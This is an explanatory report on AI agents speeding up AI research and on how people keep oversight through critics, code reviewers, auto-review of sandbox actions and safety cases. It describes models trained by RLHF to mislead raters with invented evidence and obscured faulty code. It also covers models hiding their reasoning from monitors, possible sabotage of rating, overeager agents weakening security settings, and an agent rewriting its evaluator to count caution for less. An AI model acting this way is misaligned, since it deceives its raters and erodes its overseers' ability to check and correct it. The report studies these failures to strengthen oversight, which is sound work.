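In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which several agents based on Claude worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, and they designed every experiment themselves.

Anthropic measured progress on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance to that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the real gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

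At 40 hours a week each, the two people would have worked about 80 hours, so the agents had ten times as long. A better comparison would give both sides the same time or budget. But $18,000 is not much for a research project, and a laboratory can add agents far more easily than it can hire researchers.

A better way to supervise strong models could help train the next generation of agents, so this project might have fed back into AI development. But Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. The agents may have found methods specific to the test setup, which is common after long optimisation against one score.

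Agents also have trouble getting better at research itself. Chen, Wang and Qu mention "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but it accumulates no knowledge of method. Human researchers learn from failed projects which kinds of idea to distrust. If an agent starts its tenth project no more skilled than when it started its first, the first nine have not increased *r*.

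### The choice of research questions

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric for Anthropic's agents, and Lin and colleagues told their proposer what to improve. Anthropic says its models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its researchers' coding agents write.

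The pattern extends beyond AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report on an Anthropic study, covers 207,000 sessions in which scientists used Claude. Developing ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2% of the sessions but 7.1% of researchers' working time. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions and 27.6% of working time. Scientists may want to keep the most interesting part of the job for themselves, so these figures don't show how well Claude would develop ideas.

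Anthropic tried to test research judgment directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction. Claude models received only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

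At these moments, the person was known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. On these figures, people would have to choose badly at more than two-thirds of all such moments for the model's choice to usually be better. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the models were tested on the same moments.

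Choosing the next step within a project is also a much smaller decision than choosing which project to start. Chen, Wang and Qu divide the choice of research direction into two problems. The first is predicting which ideas will succeed, which an experiment can later confirm or refute. LM2LM trains this ability. The second is deciding what deserves evaluation at all, which no proof checker or test suite can settle. Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, so the ability to decide what deserves evaluation may improve more slowly.

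Anthropic argues that progress could accelerate even if models never learn to choose good questions. It says most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could set the direction, which is a small share of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. If setting the direction takes 5% of a researcher's time, each researcher could direct up to 20 times as much work.

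This calculation counts only the time it takes to direct the work. But someone who directs 20 times as much work has 20 times as many decisions to make, and a poorly chosen question wastes all the computing power spent answering it. Because computing power is scarce, the quality of those decisions might limit progress more than the time they take.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) prefer developing AI that works well with human researchers, from the first idea to the experiment, over AI that improves itself autonomously. They consider this safer and more achievable. Weston also helped develop self-rewarding models.

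### How much has research sped up?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

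Others think it was much lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough, low-confidence guess that AI sped up the staff's work by about 1.55 times. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report warns that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

Anthropic has since begun to measure how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. That share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026). Anthropic said Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area it measured.

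OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

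METR tried to measure the output of research, rather than inputs such as hours, code and experiments. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, it had access to information about Anthropic's training and computing power, and to the results of unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, though with great uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

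The estimate uses Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, which covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed confidential material from the published report, including most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual.

If METR is right, AI models already help noticeably to make better AI models, mainly by assisting people. That would show that feedback exists, but not that it sustains itself. Suppose research used to run at a speed of 1 and now runs at 1.9. The effect is fading if later models raise the speed to 2.3 and then 2.4, but compounding if they raise it to 3.6 and then 6.9. We can't tell which is happening from a single before-and-after comparison.

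Pachocki has a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects jumps in ability over the next few years to be as large as recent ones or larger. Jumps of the same size would amount to acceleration only if they came closer together. He has not published the internal results, so outsiders cannot check how strongly they favour acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance. CSET also points out that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

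### When the system rewrites its own evaluator

A system's self-improvement can speed up, or its aim can change, and either danger can occur without the other. The danger of a changed aim arises when the system revises its own evaluator.

Suppose a developer grades a research agent on speed and caution, each out of 100, and gives them equal weight. The agent gets 90 for speed and 60 for caution, so its grade is 75. It then proposes that caution count for only 30%, because most of the experiments it delayed turned out to be harmless. Under the new rule, the same agent gets 81. The next agent trains under this rule and gets 95 for speed and 50 for caution, for a grade of 81.5.

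The grades inside the loop have risen from 75 to 81 to 81.5, but the original rule would give the new agent 72.5, which is below the starting grade. The new agent will also judge the next proposed change by the new rule, which takes fewer points off for a further loss of caution.

The loop can't detect a mistake in its current rule, because that rule is its only standard. A developer who graded every new agent by the original rule would see the grades fall. But lower grades alone wouldn't show that the change was wrong, since the original rule may have been too cautious. Someone has to decide what the agent is for, and a higher score under either rule can't settle that.

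A Gödel machine would not drift in this way, because it accepts only changes it can prove are better by its existing goal. Nobody knows how to prove such a thing about a large language model and its successor. The research literature is also a poor guide to how often aims drift. Chen, Wang and Qu say that their own classification records who checks an improvement against the current criterion, on the assumption that the criterion is still the right one.

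An aim can also drift without anyone deliberately rewriting the evaluator. Anthropic warns that the rare misaligned behaviour in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. If such behaviour affects one task in 1,000 and becomes 1.5 times as common with each new model, it will affect nearly 6% of tasks after ten generations. People could stop this increase if they noticed the behaviour while it was still rare.

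OpenAI notices such habits mainly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing this text, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

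## What people still do in critic systems, and how well

If monitoring becomes less reliable, developers have to decide which judgments to leave with people. People already make fewer judgments than they did when Saunders and colleagues paid labellers to read every summary. But even for the self-rewarding models, people wrote the scoring prompt and decided when to stop training. Only some of this work would remain if critics made no mistakes.

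### What a perfect critic would leave for people to do

Today, a rater who works with a critic has to delete false comments, such as the claim that a path with two dots would escape from /safedir. This need is technical, and it shrinks as critics become more precise. If a critic found every bug in a program and never invented one, the rater would have nothing to delete.

People also supply information the critic doesn't have. An engineer may know that another team relies on a function's odd behaviour, or that the company will remove the function next week. In a 2025 talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz said that the reviewer often has no access to the developer's intentions or the full environment, so it has to make calculated guesses. Developers can provide much of this information by giving the critic more to read, but sometimes the information doesn't exist yet because the person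 hasn't decided what she wants.

In the file-access task, for example, one version of the function might refuse every symlink, while another follows those that stay inside the directory. Both are secure, and the strict version is simpler, but it breaks some legitimate uses. A critic can explain this and may predict which version the user would choose, but the choice is still hers. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. They add that human values keep changing, and that an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

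That argument is stronger for what a person wants than for what would serve her well. A rater may prefer a long, friendly answer that gives her the wrong dose of a medicine. Deciding what counts as good therefore means choosing the standard, and people can still misjudge whether an answer meets it.

Finally, someone has to be accountable for releasing a model. If the model causes harm, a manager can lose her job and a court can order the company to pay, but a critic cannot be penalized in any comparable way. A better evaluator would make the release decision easier, but it would not settle who is responsible for that decision. A society could let companies release any model that an automated evaluator approves and still hold them liable for the results. Whether to allow this and what standard to apply are choices about authority, and a more accurate evaluator would not settle them.

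Jain and colleagues give another reason to keep people involved: capable AI systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process. People can do this too, but institutions have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. This need for people is technical, since a reliable way to detect sabotage would remove it. A more accurate critic wouldn't be enough, because the critic itself might be under suspicion.

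### OpenAI's code reviewer

At OpenAI, an automated reviewer reviews every pull request, or proposed code change. Trębacz and colleagues drew on the CriticGPT research but gave it access to the whole codebase and let it run code. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

The engineer who wrote a change decides what to do about each of the AI reviewer's comments. Engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments, often with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues call the reviewer a support tool, not a replacement for careful judgment. They don't say whether a second engineer must approve a change before it goes into the codebase.

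Over 80% of developers' reactions to the comments were positive. That suggests the comments are useful, but the figure covers only comments that someone reacted to, and people can react before they know whether a comment is right. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade the comments, but the engineers found it hard to judge comments about code they didn't maintain. Trębacz said that several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that it was right.

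The time it takes to check a comment is part of the rule for deciding which comments are worth making. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post findings that maximise

`P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm`

Suppose a comment is 80% likely to be right. It takes ten minutes to check, saves an hour if it is right, and wastes another five minutes if it is wrong. Its expected value is 48 − 10 − 1 = 37 minutes. With the same checking time and the same loss if wrong, a comment about a spelling mistake that is 95% likely to be right but saves only two minutes has an expected value of about −8 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

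This rule assumes that someone checks the comments. If developers accept them unread, they save the ten minutes, but a false alarm can lead to a bad edit. Getting no comments may be more dangerous, because the developer has nothing to check and may conclude that the code is safe.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. In her talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI was already starting to see people depend on the reviewer for verification. The company tracks how many problems still get through, and she said this wasn't a prominent problem yet. Her team also found that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, and a count of later fixes leaves out undiscovered bugs.

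The reviewer and the code generator are also the same model. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself, and authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for code written by people. Some of the 64% that get no comment probably contain mistakes that the model missed both when writing the code and when reviewing it, and an engineer's own reading would add the most there.

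### From approving actions to approving training runs

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files but can't, for example, use the internet freely. Until April 2026, a user had to approve each action outside the sandbox or turn off the restrictions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users approved commands they didn't fully understand. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had told Codex to run any command beginning with "python", which allows it to do almost anything.

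OpenAI now offers a mode in Codex in which a second agent, rather than the user, reviews actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 would previously have needed the user's approval. The second agent approves 713 of these and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer method for four of the seven and asks the user about the other three, so the user makes three decisions instead of 720.

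In tests with artificial examples, the second agent rejected 90.3% of harmful actions that came from Codex being overeager, such as weakening security settings. It rejected 99.3% of attempts to run hostile code or leak data after an outsider had planted instructions for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people can still mislead the agent, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions. They don't report how many of the same actions a human user would have stopped, so the tests can't show whether the agent is safer than the tired user it replaces.

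Similar changes have happened in training. OpenAI's contractors read every critique they graded for CriticGPT, whereas DeepSeek eventually replaced expert grading with automatic labels. People have moved from making each judgment to overseeing the process, so they make fewer decisions, but each one covers more cases.

A safety case is meant to support decisions of this size. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

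OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

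Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so inattention would stop the training instead of letting it continue, as happens when an inattentive user approves every command.

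Another OpenAI guideline is that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, including generating data and scoring answers. If a developer found that a critic had been giving bad scores for a month, they could use this record to find which labels to throw out and which models had been trained on them.

OpenAI's guidelines suggest that developers clean up training data with both AI agents and manual review, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company uses or releases the finished model.

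OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews that a model has to pass, one before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

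Nearly everyone in this arrangement works for the company or sits on its foundation's board, but in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce and Goodfire will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations and study models during training. The four can find and publish problems, but there is no sign that they can stop a training run.

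According to the same news report, California has sued OpenAI over what the state calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. The court hasn't ruled on these claims. But the case shows why companies can't hand over responsibility when they let software do the checking, since California is suing OpenAI itself.

### Whether people and AI judge better together

Having a person work with an AI system doesn't reliably improve the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, a team is more likely to beat both of its members when people are better than the AI at the task, or when the AI does only parts of it.

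A strong AI system's answers are hard for a person to improve. Suppose the system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person who reverses ten of its answers at random will, on average, spoil nine correct ones and fix one mistake. She improves the total only if more than half of the answers she reverses were wrong, even though only a tenth of all the answers were.

Jain and colleagues avoided this problem in fact-checking. They built an AI checker that searched the web, chose evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini model, used the most common verdict, and treated the share of runs that agreed with it as the checker's confidence.

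The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. When people judged these sentences and the checker judged the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. The effect depended on whether the checker's own verdict was right:

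| What raters saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
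| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters relied too much on the checker when they saw its verdict with a confidence score or an explanation. The full explanation helped most when the checker was right, raising accuracy from 71.3% to between 84% and 86%, and did the most harm when the checker was wrong. Showing evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that raised raters' overall accuracy on these sentences by a clear margin. With evidence alone, they were right 79.3% of the time when the checker was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as their 61.5% without help.

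The whole system reached 91.3% accuracy when evidence-assisted raters judged the low-confidence sentences. This was two points higher than with unassisted raters, but practice may explain part of the gain, because many of the assisted raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, the system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. By then, evidence no longer helped practised raters, and the full explanation with a confidence score made them less accurate. Skilled raters may therefore do worse with help that suits beginners.

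Shi and colleagues looked for the same kind of benefit on a wider range of safety questions. On 12.7% of them, a panel of unaided people was right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 78.0% right, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. People can therefore add to Sonnet's accuracy, but the help they received tended to reduce how much they could add.

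The loss was clear when raters judged plans for AI agents. They recognised 89.7% of the detailed dangerous plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. These comparisons are again observational. Raters with help were more accurate on safe plans, so a developer who looked only at the number of false alarms would see an improvement.

Offering alternatives didn't fix the problem. Raters saw Sonnet's suggestions in random order and without confidence scores, but when its top suggestion was wrong and another was right, they rarely chose the right one. In such cases, on questions about whether a model was lying, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

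These results suggest that CriticGPT's human-AI teams, which did no better overall than the critic alone, are typical. They also show that a human rater adds most where the critic is weak and she can still recognize its mistakes, and adds little if she only reads its conclusion and decides whether it sounds right.

### Models that learn to convince raters

The raters in those studies followed bad advice from models that nobody had trained to win their approval. RLHF does train a model to win approval, so it can make the problem worse. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied critiques of critiques.)

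In one study, people had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model more convincing but no more often correct. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often in the reading task and about 18 points more often in the programming task.

The model had learned several ways to get mistakes past the raters. In the reading task, it defended wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. In programming, it wrote faulty code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. Nobody had told it to deceive the raters, but training had rewarded the mistakes they failed to catch.

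These models were small by today's standards, and the raters had only a few minutes to check a program. But a stronger model would give raters harder answers to check, and more time would make every label more expensive. The raters also worked without a critic. One might have helped them, as it helped the AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### What a few hundred human votes changed

Raters may still be the best source of information about what users want, even though they can be fooled. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could use that information. Ten agents, each running on a different frontier model, received the same Nvidia base model. Over six days, each agent chose the training data, wrote the code and decided which version to submit. People did none of this work, although the organisers stepped in once, after the agents had reserved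 so much memory that some chips were unusable.

Visitors then typed questions, read two answers to each without knowing which models had written them, and voted for the better one. Each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, with the questions, both answers and the votes. The organisers didn't tell the agents what patterns the votes contained. The agents had three more days to improve their models before a new round of voting.

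Nvidia's own assistant, made from the same base model, took part in both rounds as a fixed point of comparison. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap to it. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to turn an even contest into one that the improved model wins about 54% of the time. The ratings adjust for the length and formatting of answers, because visitors strongly favoured long ones. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that weren't ties.

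The most visible change was in answer length. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, with a typical answer of 61 tokens (words or parts of words). After the agent read the votes, that grew to 508 tokens, and the model's gap to Nvidia's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. The rating adjustment should remove credit for length alone, but a longer answer can also contain more of what the user needs. Another agent's model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so length can't explain every gain.

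The models hardly improved on standard benchmarks, where the median gain was 2% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's assistant. Models that gained more votes weren't the ones that gained on benchmarks. This may mean that the votes contained information that benchmarks miss, or that the agents learned to please visitors without making their models more capable.

An agent that trains a model on votes has no incentive to protect qualities that voters don't notice. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points, but its score for giving useful help on a test of harmful requests also rose, from 2.6 to 24.5. The first set of instructions hadn't mentioned safety, and visitors voted on responses to whatever they chose to ask.

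It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the votes, because the agents could use other data and had three extra days of training. A fairer test would give a second copy of each agent the same time and computing power without the votes. The agents improved models they had trained themselves, but those models didn't go on to train anything, so the experiment covers only one part of a recursive process.

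The final ranking depended on a human decision about what counts as good. When Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra was about level with Nvidia's assistant, at 1,061 points to 1,054. Without the adjustment, Nvidia's assistant led by 1,134 to 1,041. More votes would make both sets of scores more precise, but people would still have to decide whether an answer deserves credit for being longer and better formatted.

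### When a person can only approve

A person who can't follow the work may contribute nothing but approval. The Codex users who approved commands they didn't understand were formally in control. A manager who can veto a training run is also formally in control, but if she has to take the safety case on trust, her veto does little except delay the run. It may even do harm, because other people assume that somebody has checked the work.

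One reply is to show people evidence instead of verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, evidence was the only form of help that improved raters' overall accuracy without making them over-reliant. But the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and the experiment covered factual claims about single sentences. A single quotation may be enough evidence for a claim about a date, but the evidence that a large program has no security holes is much longer, and a person may need a critic to make sense of it.

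In programming, a critic could supply a test instead of a quotation. If the critic only comments that a prefix check is unsafe, the rater has to trust it, but she can see the fault herself if it supplies a short script that opens /safedir_backup/passwords.txt. This works only for faults that a test can demonstrate. No short script can show that the code has no faults, which is what a person approving a release most wants to know.

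Another reply is to plant known errors among the cases that people review. Suppose a developer adds 20 bugs to a program, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If she also found 60% of the real bugs, there were about 50, and she missed about 20. A reviewer who approves everything would find none of the planted bugs, so the developer would quickly notice.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. In the CriticGPT experiments, people found the planted bugs harder than the natural ones, which would make a reviewer look worse than she is. RSI Arena planted much easier errors by adding comparisons in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 261 of these 269 checks, which shows they were reading the answers but is little evidence that they could catch a subtle mistake.

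Saunders and colleagues set a more demanding test with hidden flaws, and labellers working alone found only 27% of them. Planted errors can therefore measure how well people review. None of these experiments tested whether people review more carefully when they know that some errors are planted.

A third possibility is to have people judge only disputed or uncertain cases, where they have time to look properly. This can work, as people raised the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' checker by judging only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. But the results imply that the checker made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were among those 280 sentences. It was confident about the other 125, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person.

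The developer could also send people a random sample of the confident cases. In a sample of 100, the checker would be wrong about eight times. But the majority vote of the human raters would be wrong about 18 times, so at least ten of their objections would be false. To audit a good checker, the developer needs reviewers who are better than the checker, or who at least have more time and better tools than ordinary raters.

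Shi and colleagues had less success with choosing cases. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than when relying on the better of the two judges alone. The main difficulty is that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 73% of the time.

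Sending cases to people only when two critics disagree has a similar weakness. AI models share many of their errors, so the two critics would often agree on a wrong answer and no person would check it.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have instead proposed limiting how far AI systems may go beyond what people can follow, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. They believe society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

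Under the proposal, companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set level of ability. At the first level, the main question would be how well people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

The levels are also difficult to measure. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much harder for people to follow without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.
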